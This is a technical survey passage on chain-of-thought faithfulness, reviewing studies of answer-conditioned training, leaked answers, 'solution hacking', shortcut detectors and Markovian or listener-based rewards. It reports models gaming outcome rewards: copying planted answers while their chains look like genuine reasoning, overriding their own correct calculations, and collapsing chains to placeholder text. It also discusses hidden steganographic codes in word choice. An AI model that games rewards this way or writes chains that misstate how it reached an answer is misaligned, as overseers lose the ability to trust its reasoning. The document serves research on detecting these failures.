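A chain of thought can stay long and earn a high likelihood reward without deriving the answer. It only has to state the right answer, because the scorer can then copy it from the chain. In the earlier example, stating only "It is 408" gave the reference answer a probability of 0.99, slightly higher than correct working did.

A chain of thought that states an answer without deriving it is rewarded only if the answer is right, so it matters how the model got the answer. The people preparing the training data may show the model the reference answer and ask for a chain that reaches it. The prompt may accidentally reveal the answer. Or the model may guess or remember an answer and then check it.

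### Chains written toward a known answer

STaR's rationalization shows the model the answer whenever it fails to solve a problem unaided. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how much showing the answer harms the trained model. They had Qwen3-8B write chains of thought for mathematics problems under two prompts, one containing only the problem and one that also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only chains that ended in the right answer, used the same 935 problems for both sets, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

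On MATH-500, a test set of 500 competition problems, the copy trained on ordinary chains scored 95.1%, practically the same as before training, while the copy trained on answer-conditioned chains scored 78.9%. On harder problems from the AIME competition, they scored 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively. The answer-conditioned copy showed no loss on the easiest MATH-500 problems and no clear loss on two multiple-choice benchmarks. The answer-conditioned chains were shorter, but length doesn't explain the lower scores, because a model trained on ordinary chains cut to the same length scored 95.0%.

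To describe what was wrong with the chains, the researchers recorded where each one first mentions the correct answer. If $\mathrm{pos}(z)$ is that position as a fraction of the chain's length, the answer-first rate of a set of chains $C$ is

$$\mathrm{AFR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{z \in C} \mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{pos}(z) < 0.2\},$$

the share of chains that state the answer in their first fifth. It was 47.4% for the answer-conditioned chains and 26.6% for the ordinary ones. The second figure shows that the measure is rough. Some problems are easy enough to answer at once, and a small number such as 2 can turn up early for other reasons.

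The model trained on answer-conditioned chains learned to state the answer early, even on test problems with no answer in the prompt. Its answer-first rate was 48.7%, against 36.5% for the other model. Part of this gap comes from length, because its test chains were also longer. On problems both models solved, measuring the answer's position in characters instead of as a fraction of the chain shrinks the gap to between 2.3 and 4.4 points. The model also failed to finish within the token limit on 7.4% of problems, against 0.4% for the other, presumably because its training chains never included a search for an unknown answer.

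Seeing the answer did little harm by itself. When the prompt included the answer along with instructions to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end, the score recovered to 90.7%. With two more neutral instructions, it reached 93.7% and 94.3%. Most of the drop in score therefore came from asking for a chain that leads to the given answer.

The experiment counts against showing the model the answer as a shortcut to the posterior that TRICE and JEPO aim for, but not against those methods. Lee and colleagues describe answer-conditioned chains as samples from that posterior, but a prompt that contains the answer doesn't sample from it. Writing chains without the answer and keeping the correct ones does, at least when the chain itself states the answer, and chains produced this way did no harm.

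Pipelines like STaR's show the model the answer only for problems it failed, which dilutes the effect. In a replica where chains generated with the answer shown made up 45.8% of the training data, the score was 4.0 points lower than with training on the ordinary chains alone.

### Answers hidden in the prompt

Answers can also leak into prompts unintentionally. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained small models with an outcome reward on mathematics problems whose prompts began with the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. The models learned to copy it, and they failed when the researchers replaced it with a wrong number. Their chains of thought still looked like ordinary reasoning. In one, the model calculated that a horse hopping around a chessboard would earn 2 carrots, raised some doubts about the route, and concluded that the maximum was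 0, the planted answer.

In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model in a similar way and then removed the planted number. In one chain of thought, the model correctly calculated that 39 students take only a mathematics class, but then cited "typical problem constraints and options" and answered 28. It had learned to override its own calculation even when there was no planted number to copy.

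A likelihood reward would probably not prevent this. The scorer also reads the question, so it can learn to copy the planted number from the question regardless of the chain. Once it does, training no longer favors a derivation over a copied answer.

### Right answers by the wrong method

A model that hasn't seen the answer can still guess it or recall it. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this on science benchmarks in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* and called it solution hacking. The model gets the final answer right, but at an essential step it replaces the derivation the problem is meant to test with a shortcut that doesn't establish the answer. In one chemistry problem, the task was to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it fits, but never calculated the percentages for the rival salts (87% and 77%). In a physics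 problem about the shape of a hanging elastic rope, it remembered that the answer is a parabola and added a two-line justification.

A chain of thought that states or guesses the answer without deriving it may still be faithful. One model wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed", and then tested a guess, so an auditor reading the chain can tell that the answer came from a guess.

The definition also depends on what the problem is meant to test, which can make it strict. In another example, a problem gives a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asks for those primes. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found the primes. The paper counts this as a hack because it replaces the intended number theory with a search. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the matching product proves that the answer is right.

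The main survey covers eleven models from 2025 and 2026. A panel of language models flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% to competition problems and 37.4% to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions. Only strong models attempted the textbook problems, but the rate still rises with difficulty when only the strongest version from each model family is counted, from 2.2% on textbook problems to 16.1% on competition problems and 26.3% on the exam. Among correct answers to the competition and exam questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest flagged share (8.2%) and GPT-4.1 the highest (44.1%).

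Doctoral-level experts labeled 300 solutions to check the panel. It wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts considered clean and missed 39% of those they considered hacked. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds, but with these error rates, misses outnumber false alarms only when more than about 30% of solutions are hacked. Below that, the panel would overstate the rate of hacking. The error rates clearly vary, since the panel flagged so few textbook solutions, but the figures for the models that hack least may still be too high.

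Telling models not to take shortcuts, and letting them decline to answer, gives a rough idea of how much their accuracy depends on shortcuts. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy on hard questions fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and cleanly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from solutions flagged for shortcuts.

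Ren and colleagues conjecture that these shortcuts come from training that rewards a matching final answer, because it makes guessing and checking better than giving up and rewards a lucky search as much as a derivation. They didn't test this with a training experiment, and their comparison of model versions doesn't settle it, since shortcuts became rarer in successive GPT and Gemini models but more common from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. If the conjecture is right, it should also apply to likelihood rewards, because they too depend on the reasoning steps only through their effect on the answer.

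Checking each step for errors would not solve the problem, because a numerical search can be free of errors. A step checker passed 14.7% of the hacked solutions and flagged errors in 53.0% of the clean ones.

### Measuring how early the answer is settled

The probability that tempts a model to blurt out the answer can also help to catch it. If a chain really derives the answer, the model shouldn't be able to give it until the derivation is well advanced. Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test used this idea to assess whole models, and Wang and colleagues adapted it to single responses in a method called TRACE. They cut the chain at successive points, force the model to answer at each, and average the reward over several sampled answers. The TRACE score is the area under the resulting curve,

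$$\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\big[\hat R \mid q, z_{\le u}\big]\, du,$$

where $z_{\le u}$ is the first fraction $u$ of the chain and $\hat R$ is the reward used in training. If that reward requires an exact match, the height of the curve is simply the probability reward for the partial chain. (A metric called CIR, covered later, resembles this score.)

Here is an invented example for 17 × 24, with the area computed by the trapezoid rule:

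| Share of the chain kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derives 408 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Copies 408 from the prompt | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

TRACE flags a response that scores higher than the model's average before training. The researchers report F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of shortcuts caught. On math problems with a planted answer, TRACE's F1 was close to 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter language model that read the chains of thought. In programming, TRACE's F1 was about 0.6, compared with less than 0.1 for a 32-billion-parameter model that read the chains.

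Zhang and colleagues instead track the model's confidence after each reasoning step, and also take the area under the resulting curve. One of their confidence measures is the likelihood of the reference answer, so their results directly test whether it reveals shortcuts. In mathematics, this measure separated responses that used a shortcut from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.748 when a professor's hint gave the answer away, and 0.947 when the answer was disguised as a question number. It failed, with an AUC of 0.100, when the researchers trained the model with a faulty checker that also accepted any multiple of 5. Those shortcuts lead to wrong answers, so the reference answer stays unlikely at every step. The likelihood can reveal only shortcuts that end in the reference answer, which are also the ones that a likelihood reward would reinforce.

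Their preferred measure needs no reference answer. After each step, they force the model to begin its answer and compute the entropy of its prediction for the next token. Low entropy means that the model has settled on something, right or wrong. These are the F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B, where ConfLens is the name of their method:

| Task and source of the shortcut | GPT-4o reading the chain | TRACE | ConfLens |
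|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, professor's hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics, answer as question number | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, faulty checker | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, professor's hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, answer in the prompt | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code, faulty checker | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

ConfLens is about as accurate as TRACE on mathematics, somewhat more accurate on code, and more than ten times faster. But the low scores in the table are weak evidence of detection, because flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.67 if half the responses were shortcuts.

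Neither paper reports a separate false-alarm rate, and a high F1 doesn't guarantee a low one. With equal numbers of shortcut and honest responses, a detector with an F1 of 0.9 could wrongly flag up to 22% of the honest ones. If only one response in a hundred were a shortcut, a detector with that 22% false-alarm rate would raise about 22 false alarms for each shortcut it caught. The researchers also chose both methods' thresholds for this comparison using labeled examples, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut wouldn't have.

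### When an early answer is innocent

Sometimes the model can answer from memory. If it has memorized that 7 × 8 = 56, it can give the answer before the chain begins, and its TRACE score will be close to 1. Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers to MMLU's recall questions were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning.

A chain that derives the answer can also reach it early and then continue. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) tracked the answer's probability after every step in several families of reasoning models. The probability typically jumped to a stable, high value well before the end, often in a single step. Stopping at that point shortened the chains by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. Suppose a chain derives 408 in the first 40% of its length and spends the rest double-checking. If the answer's probability is 0.05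 before that point and 0.95 after it, the chain scores 0.59, although its derivation is as good as that of the chain that scored 0.34.

Wang and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest measuring how much training has raised the scores on questions known to contain no loophole. They also note that models rely less on their chains of thought after training on multiple-choice questions and certain logic puzzles, where guessing is easy.

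An early signal may not reflect a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) trained a probe on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answering questions with four options. Just before a chain first mentioned an option that the model would later reject, the probe identified that option 79.4% of the time and the final answer only 30.3% of the time. It was mostly detecting what the model was about to write. The study did not reproduce the early signal that Boppana and colleagues found, but it used a smaller model and does not present its result as contradicting theirs. Forced answers could have a similar weakness if the model repeats whichever option it was just considering.

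A more decisive test is to remove the suspected hint or replace it with a wrong one, as both groups did to label their examples, but this requires knowing what the hint is. Wang and colleagues tried to find the loophole automatically by sorting responses into two groups by TRACE score and asking a language model to compare them. The model identified the planted problem numbers. However, they had already told it in the prompt that suspicious cases typically have hints at the beginning, so this is weak evidence that the method would find an unknown loophole.

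The researchers expect that penalizing high scores during training would teach models to take the same shortcuts while holding back the answer until the end of the chain, though they haven't tested this.

### Penalizing leaks and deleting the answer

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, used likelihood to block leaks during training. Their method, ReQueR, trains one model to rewrite questions so that other models solve them more often. The easiest way to succeed is to slip the answer into the rewritten question. ReQueR therefore subtracts a full point from the reward when a separate judge model finds the reference answer much easier to predict after the rewrite:

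$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(a^* \mid \text{original question})}{\mathrm{PPL}(a^* \mid \text{rewritten question})} > 5.$$

On a test set with planted leaks, a threshold of 4 caught 87.3% of them, and 96.7% of its flags were correct. A threshold of 10 caught only 50.2%. The penalty raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points in the main comparisons.

It also catches leaks that a search for the answer would miss. For a question whose answer is 7, writing "seven" in the rewrite reduced the perplexity from 35.81 to 1.10, and writing "$2^3 - 1$" reduced it to 2.05. A rewrite of "What is 1 + 1?" caused no false alarm, because the answer was already easy to predict. But perplexity can't fall below 1, so if the perplexity starts at 5 or less, the penalty can never apply, even when the rewrite leaks the answer.

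The penalty for questions can't be applied unchanged to chains of thought. One leak it caught was a statement that a polynomial has three real roots, giving 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 in total. That reveals too much in a rewritten question, but in a chain of thought it is the outline of a solution. If 408 is a single token, correct working for 17 × 24 raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.95, which cuts the perplexity by a factor of 19. The penalty would therefore punish the chain it should reward. One could apply it only to the opening of the chain, but easy questions would then cause the same false alarms as with TRACE.

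Deleting the answer from the chain before scoring seems simpler. Lee and colleagues tried something close to this on their training data. They took the 438 answer-conditioned chains that stated the answer in their first fifth and cut the line where it first appeared, about 1.4% of a typical chain. Training on the edited chains gave 88.8% on MATH-500, compared with 64.2% for the originals and 94.0% for ordinary chains on the same problems. Removing the early statement thus recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, but the rest of the chain still showed signs of having been written toward a known answer.

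If deletion were used as a scoring rule, a model could get around it more easily. It could write "one more than 407" or leave in a check such as 17 × 20 + 17 × 4, from which the scorer can easily recover the number. Deletion would also remove the last line of a real derivation. It would not help with the thallium salt, where the chain could describe the compound without naming it and still never rule out the alternatives.

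## Markovian training: hiding the question from the scorer

A scorer that sees the question can assign the reference answer a high probability for reasons unrelated to the chain of thought. It may have memorized that 7 × 8 is 56, or it may copy a number planted in the prompt. The obvious remedy is to delete the question before scoring. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues trained models this way in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (first released in 2024, last revised in March 2026). The name comes from Markov processes, in which the future depends only on the present state. Here the chain is the state, and the model has to answer from it alone.

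### From question to chain to answer

For each question, the model in training writes several chains of thought. A frozen copy of the original model also writes one, $z'$, as a baseline. The training program then removes the question, places the reference answer after each chain and computes

$$R(z) = \ln p(a^* \mid z) - \ln p(a^* \mid z').$$

It standardizes the rewards within the batch and makes the better chains more likely, much as GRPO does. If all the chains in a batch answer one question and share one baseline chain, the second term cancels, like the no-chain score discussed earlier. That term mattered more in the 2025 version, where Viteri and colleagues compared rewards with a running average over different questions.

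The 2025 version used a frozen copy of the model as the scorer, so training changed only the chains. In the 2026 version, the model being trained also computes the reward, and the chain rule adds a term to the gradient that trains it to predict the reference answer, as in JEPO. But here that term can't teach the model to go straight from the question to a memorized answer, because the scorer doesn't see the question.

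This reward encourages sufficiency directly. Cross-entropy is never smaller than entropy, so

$$H(a^* \mid z) \le -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(a^* \mid z)\big],$$

and raising the average of $\ln p(a^* \mid z)$ lowers a ceiling on how uncertain a reader of the chain can be about the reference answer. (A reward called SR, covered later, also targets sufficiency.)

The 2025 version shows how this can change a chain when the task is to add fifteen numbers below 100. Before training, Mistral 7B listed the numbers, gave a total of 2314 (the correct total was 1020) and then produced text that looks like part of a web page. After training, on another such sum, it kept a running total, adding one number at a time. It made one mistake, writing 609 + 95 = 694, so a reader can find the exact line that made the final answer 814 instead of 824.

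### What the length cap and the KL penalty prevent

The cap on the chain's length should stop the model from simply writing out the text it has to predict, by keeping the chain shorter than that text. On Wikipedia, Viteri and colleagues gave the model 200 tokens of an article and 50 tokens of chain to help predict the next 100 tokens. The cap doesn't prevent this in question answering, where the chains (150 tokens on GSM8K in the 2025 version) are far longer than the answers. There, the researchers rely on the difficulty of guessing the answer without working it out. During training, the chains increasingly contained the answer word for word, in up to 90% of cases for addition. That is fine if the working comes before the answer, but nothing in the reward requires this.

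A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 keeps the chains close to what the original model would have written. The penalized objective can also be read as a description length, as Viteri and colleagues point out. The quantity $-\ln p(a^* \mid z)$ is the number of nats it takes to encode the answer for someone who already has the chain. The KL divergence is the cost of the chain itself, counted relative to the original model's habits. Training therefore minimizes

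$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(a^* \mid z)\big] + 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid q)\,\|\,p_0(z \mid q)\big),$$

a total in which each nat spent on the chain counts for a tenth of a nat spent on the answer.

The penalty is partly meant to discourage steganography, which here means hiding a code in word choice. A rough calculation suggests that the penalty alone is too weak for this. Signaling one of 1,000 possible answers through word choice takes about $\ln 1000 = 6.9$ nats, which adds a penalty of 0.69, while raising the answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.95 increases the reward by 6.86. Viteri and colleagues also rely on the inductive biases of gradient descent, because training can reinforce such a code only after the model happens to produce it, and plain working is much easier to find.

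The penalty also does not discourage copying the question into the chain of thought. The original model often begins by restating the problem, so a restatement adds almost nothing to the penalty.

### The same training with the question in view

To find out what hiding the question does, one has to train a twin model in the same way but let its scorer read the question along with the chain. In 2025 Viteri and colleagues left this comparison out because of the extra work and computing time. They added it in 2026, which gives the ordinary likelihood reward a direct test. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

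| Benchmark | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 6.2 points on GSM8K and 13.2 on MMLU. On ARC-Challenge, the model without the question scored 1.3 points higher, which is probably noise. The average drop across all the question-answering tasks was 3 to 4 points, so a short chain can contain most of the information these models need to answer.

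The large gains over the starting point are less impressive than they look. MMLU questions have four options, so 21.4% is worse than guessing, and a model that scores that low is mostly failing at the format. On GSM8K, the LaTRO paper reports 76.8% for Llama 3.1 8B before training, with the question in view. In the 2025 version of the Markovian experiments, the same model started at 35.9% with the question hidden, and three runs ended at 58.2%, 62.9% and 69.1%. Much of what the model learned must have been how to fit its usual reasoning into 150 tokens and end it in a form the reader can use.

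The difference between the twins is more informative than either one's gain. It isn't clear why that difference is largest on MMLU. Many MMLU questions test recall, and a model that recognizes the right option has little reasoning to write down. It may leave out something the reader needs, such as which letter belongs to which option. If so, part of the ordinary reward's advantage on MMLU comes from information that never enters the chain. But a tight cap would also lower accuracy on long questions, and these figures don't separate the two explanations.

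### Does a damaged chain hurt more?

The main evidence that the models depend on their chains of thought comes from damaging the chains. Viteri and colleagues delete random characters, replace characters with random ones, or cut off the beginning or the end, at rates from 0% to 100%, and measure how far the log-probability of the reference answer falls. It falls systematically more for the models that answer without the question than for their counterparts that see it. The researchers take this as a sign of stronger causal reliance on the chain.

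Some of that difference is guaranteed in advance. A reader who can see the question still has the question when the chain is ruined, and a reader who can't see it has nothing. Here is an invented example in which both readers get the same chain:

| Question and reader | Probability after the intact chain | After a destroyed chain | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8, question visible | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
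| 7 × 8, question hidden | 0.995 | 0.01 | 4.60 |
| 17 × 24, question visible | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 |
| 17 × 24, question hidden | 0.95 | 0.001 | 6.86 |

For 17 × 24, the reader without the question loses 3.91 nats more. This difference is $\ln(0.05/0.001)$, which is how much the question alone helps, and it would exist even if training had changed nothing. Measuring what training contributed would require running the damage test with the question visible to both models or hidden from both.

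The 2025 version had a different problem. It compared how much the reference answer's log-probability fell when trained chains were damaged with how much it fell when untrained chains were damaged. At 100% damage, both kinds of chain become the same useless text, so the score the reader gives the answer after damage cancels out of the comparison. This leaves $\ln p(a^* \mid z) - \ln p(a^* \mid z')$, which is the reward itself, as Viteri and colleagues note. At high levels of damage, the test can therefore only confirm that training raised the reward.

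Arithmetic is the exception in the 2026 comparison, with no gap between the twins. This is perhaps because no model of this size can add fifteen numbers without writing down the steps, so even a model that sees the question has to depend on its chain. Running totals may also be redundant enough to survive some damage, which would shrink the hidden-question model's losses. It would help to distinguish these explanations if one changed a single running total and checked whether each twin carries the error through to its answer. In the 2025 version, cutting just the last 10% of an arithmetic chain began to hurt early in training, which makes sense because the final total is at the end.

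None of this makes the reliance unreal. If a developer deploys the model with the question hidden, its answer can only come from the chain. In Jia and colleagues' terms, completeness then holds exactly, with $I(q; a \mid z) = 0$. A developer who puts the question back into the context loses that guarantee. (In a related approach covered later, Jia and colleagues hide the question only while they update the weights.)

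### Passing the test without reasoning

A chain can pass the tests of sufficiency, completeness and necessity without containing any reasoning, because it can simply restate the question for the reader. Suppose the chain for 7 × 8 is just "The problem is 7 × 8," and the reader answers 56 from memory. The chain is sufficient because it settles what the reader will answer, complete because the reader sees nothing else, and necessary because changing the 8 to a 9 changes the answer to 63.

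Something close to this happened with Wikipedia text. In one example late in training, the excerpt described the town of Boones Mill, Virginia, and ended at "the town has". The trained chain copied sentences from the beginning and end of the excerpt and stopped at exactly those words when it reached the cap. It scored 0.34 nats better than the untrained model's chain, which had invented an economy based on agriculture. Copying the relevant facts is a sensible way to use 50 tokens, but it produces a summary rather than reasoning. The paper's question-answering samples also include chains that restate the question and name the answer.

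As with the bare assertion "It is 408", the protection comes from the task's difficulty. If the reader can't work out 17 × 24 in one step, a copy of the question won't help, and the chain has to include some of the working or the result. A GSM8K problem is usually a few sentences long, so the cap leaves room to copy much of it and add a short calculation.

The other limitation is that the chain may not show how the model reached its answer. Hiding the question from the scorer doesn't constrain the model that writes the chain, which still has the full prompt. If that model picks an answer first and justifies it afterwards, the scorer will still reach the same answer from the text. Likewise, a planted hint can no longer affect the scorer's answer directly, but the model writing the chain can still argue for the hinted option without mentioning the hint.

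Viteri and colleagues write that they show sufficiency and do not claim full faithfulness, which is accurate. Their earlier version made the stronger claim that changing the chain necessarily changes the prediction, which isn't true of a chain that states its result three times.

### Chains that other models can use

If the writer and the reader had developed a private code, the chains should be useless to other models. Viteri and colleagues tested this by giving Llama's chains to Mistral, Phi 3.5 Mini and GPT-2. As Llama's training went on, the reference answers became more likely under these models too. They included GPT-2 because such a small, old model was unlikely to be able to decode a sophisticated hidden message. This is good evidence against a private code, and it became more important in 2026, when the researchers began to train the writer and the reader together.

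Transfer to GPT-2 is weaker evidence of good reasoning, because GPT-2 can't solve many word problems but can copy a number from its input. A chain that states the answer without deriving it would transfer just as well.

Transfer between models is also common without Markovian training. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave chains from one of five reasoning models to the others, along with the question, after having another model delete any explicit statement of the answer. On 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench, which involve calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes, sharing a chain raised the models' agreement from 25% to as much as 66%. On a second task, describing the rule behind a set of examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62%.

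Some of this was agreement on wrong answers. DAPO-Qwen-32B solved 41% of the medical problems with its own chains and 38% with an empty one, but only 25% with chains from the weaker OpenThinker-7B. So a chain written by one model can lead another to its conclusion even when that conclusion is wrong. Pal and colleagues also trained two small models with an outcome reward. The chains of one, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, became more persuasive without becoming more correct. Agreement among the models that read them rose from 0.11 to 0.39, while those models' accuracy stayed level (0.30 before, 0.29 after).

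A chain of thought that transfers contains something other models can use. This doesn't show that the answer of the model that wrote it depended on it. Pal and colleagues treat transfer as related to faithfulness but distinct from it.

Giving the reader only part of the chain makes it harder to pass the test by copying the answer, which usually comes near the end. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, did this with 84,396 chains from 12 models. Two much weaker models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, received progressively longer openings of each chain and had to finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B gave the most accurate answers, but its chains ranked 11th by how often the weaker models succeeded. Kimi-K2-Thinking, however, was third in accuracy and first in usefulness to the weaker models, so the paper overstates its result when it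 concludes that the best performers rank lowest. Over all 12 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and usefulness was −0.39. There is no evidence here that more accurate models automatically write chains that others can follow.

Some chains mention the correct answer early, which would let a weak model succeed by copying it. When Roytburg and colleagues used only the text before the answer first appeared, the ranking stayed largely the same (an average correlation of 0.84).

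### REMUL: rewarding chains that others can finish

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, turned this kind of test into a reward. Their method, REMUL, trains a speaker model with the help of three listeners, each from a different model family and all with about 14 billion parameters. The speaker writes a chain and an answer $a$. The training program cuts the chain after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and gives each listener the question and each of the three openings. The listeners continue the reasoning to an answer of their own, and the reward counts how many of the nine match the speaker's:

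$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathbf{1}\{a_{ij} = a\}.$$

Unlike the scorer in Markovian training, REMUL's listeners see the question, read only part of the chain, and have to agree with the speaker rather than with the reference answer. The reward therefore needs no reference answer, but it also rewards mistakes that the speaker and listeners share.

A speaker could exploit it in at least two ways. It could announce its answer in the first few lines, so that every listener copies it. Or it could choose the answer that the listeners would give anyway, which requires no chain of thought on an easy question. Viteri and colleagues' setup prevents the second, because a reader that can't see the question has no answer of its own.

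The researchers trained on 1,250 reasoning puzzles and tested on four other benchmarks. The table below shows Qwen3-14B's averages over those four. The last two columns show results from versions of Lanham and colleagues' early-answering and added-mistakes tests, where a higher value means the answer depends more on the chain.

| Training | Accuracy | Hint mentioned | Early answering | Added mistakes |
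|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Outcome reward only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.428 | 0.697 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 | 0.728 |
| Reward for mentioning hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.389 | 0.672 |

The listener reward alone improved all three measures of faithfulness but lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, and by 2.2 points for a second speaker, Phi-4-reasoning-plus. An outcome reward raised accuracy but reduced faithfulness. Adding the two rewards together lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and hints appeared in fewer chains than before training.

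REMUL therefore separates the two goals. It first trains the chains with the listener reward, then trains a small set of additional weights to predict the correct final answer after the chain, without training on the chain's own tokens. This second step recovered the lost accuracy and brought a net gain of 1.8 points, but it removed about two fifths of the improvement in hint mentions and early answering, and about a quarter of the improvement under added mistakes. The step closely resembles the supervised term in JEPO and LaTRO, and these figures are some of the best evidence so far that such training weakens the link between the chain and the answer, although only modestly.

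The rise in the early-answering score also counts against the simplest exploit, in which speakers learn to give their answers early in the chain. If they had done so, a shortened chain would have been enough to answer correctly, and the score would have dropped. However, this test measures how often the model is right after each cut, so a model that gets worse overall may score higher for that reason alone. This may have raised the listener-only model's score, but it can't explain the result for REMUL, which became more accurate.

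The gains in hint mentions are less certain than the averages suggest. On the first benchmark, the hint changed the model's answer in only about 60 cases, so the increase from 56.7% to 59.3% amounts to one additional chain that mentions the hint. On the largest benchmark, with about 1,250 such cases, the increase of 2.8 points is about one and a half standard errors. The rate did rise on all four benchmarks for both speakers, which suggests a real effect. However, the researchers detected mentions by searching for phrases such as "you said" or "I agree", and this sort of loose matching gave much higher rates in Young's comparison of classifiers. The trained model also changed its answer to match the hint more often, in 41.8% of cases instead of 38.6%.

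The last row of the table shows that the hint test can mislead. When Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded the model directly for mentioning hints, it mentioned them far more often, but its answers became less sensitive to mistakes in the chain. A model can therefore learn to acknowledge a hint without relying any more on the rest of its chain.

Having several different listeners also seems to matter. With three copies of the speaker's own model as listeners, accuracy held up on the two benchmarks used for this comparison, but most of the gain in hint mentions disappeared. With a single listener drawn at random each time, accuracy fell below the untrained model's on both. A speaker trained only with copies of itself as listeners can presumably leave out steps that all the copies would fill in the same way.

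## Rewarding dependence on the reasoning: CIR, SR and CRoS

A likelihood reward favors chains of thought that make the right answer likely, whether or not the model needs them. Researchers can also reward the answer's dependence on the chain. They alter the chain, measure how much the answer changes, and add the result to the reward. Two groups tried this in 2026 and disagreed about one such reward, CIR. One found that it improved reasoning, and the other found that it emptied the chains of content.

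### Two scores for a chain

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, introduced two scores at Stanford. Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR, builds on the early-answering test. It cuts a chain of $T$ tokens after the first $k$ and reads off $p_k$, the probability that the model then gives to its own final answer. It compares this with $p_T$, the probability after the whole chain:

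$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the model's answer and anything else. The divergence is 0 if $p_k$ equals $p_T$, and with natural logarithms it can't exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69.

CIR resembles TRACE, which uses the same kind of curve to detect shortcuts. In the invented example for TRACE, the probability of 408 along the chain that derives it was 0.05, 0.05, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.95. The divergences at the first four points are 0.49, 0.49, 0.33 and 0.10, so CIR is about 0.36. The chain that copied 408 from the prompt gets about 0.01, because the answer was likely from the start.

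Sufficiency of Reasoning, or SR, uses a second model, gpt-4o-mini, as a verifier. The program deletes the answer wherever it appears word for word, which leaves an edited chain $z'$. It then asks the verifier to follow the reasoning to an answer, once with the question and once without:

$$\mathrm{SR} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat a(q, z') = \hat a(z'), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

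where $\hat a$ is the verifier's answer. Despite its name, SR is closer to what Jia, Benton and Easley call completeness, because it asks whether the question adds anything once the chain is known. But it asks this about the verifier, and the model that wrote the chain may have used the question in ways the verifier doesn't. The formula also doesn't require the verifier's answer to match the model's. CIR corresponds to necessity.

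### Forty tasks under an outcome reward

The Stanford researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles with automatic graders. Each task had 20,000 training examples, and the model had up to 1,024 tokens for its chain of thought. The reward depended only on the answer.

With the outcome reward, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. Each score held steady or rose on the remaining tasks. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means that cutting the chain barely changed the model's answer. A developer who trains with this reward therefore can't count on getting chains that affect the model's answer.

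On a task that required a series of changes to a grid of numbers, accuracy improved while the chains shrank to vague plans. By the end of training on futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, Llama 3.2 3B's entire chain was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions. So chains can collapse under an outcome reward too, even when the answers are short.

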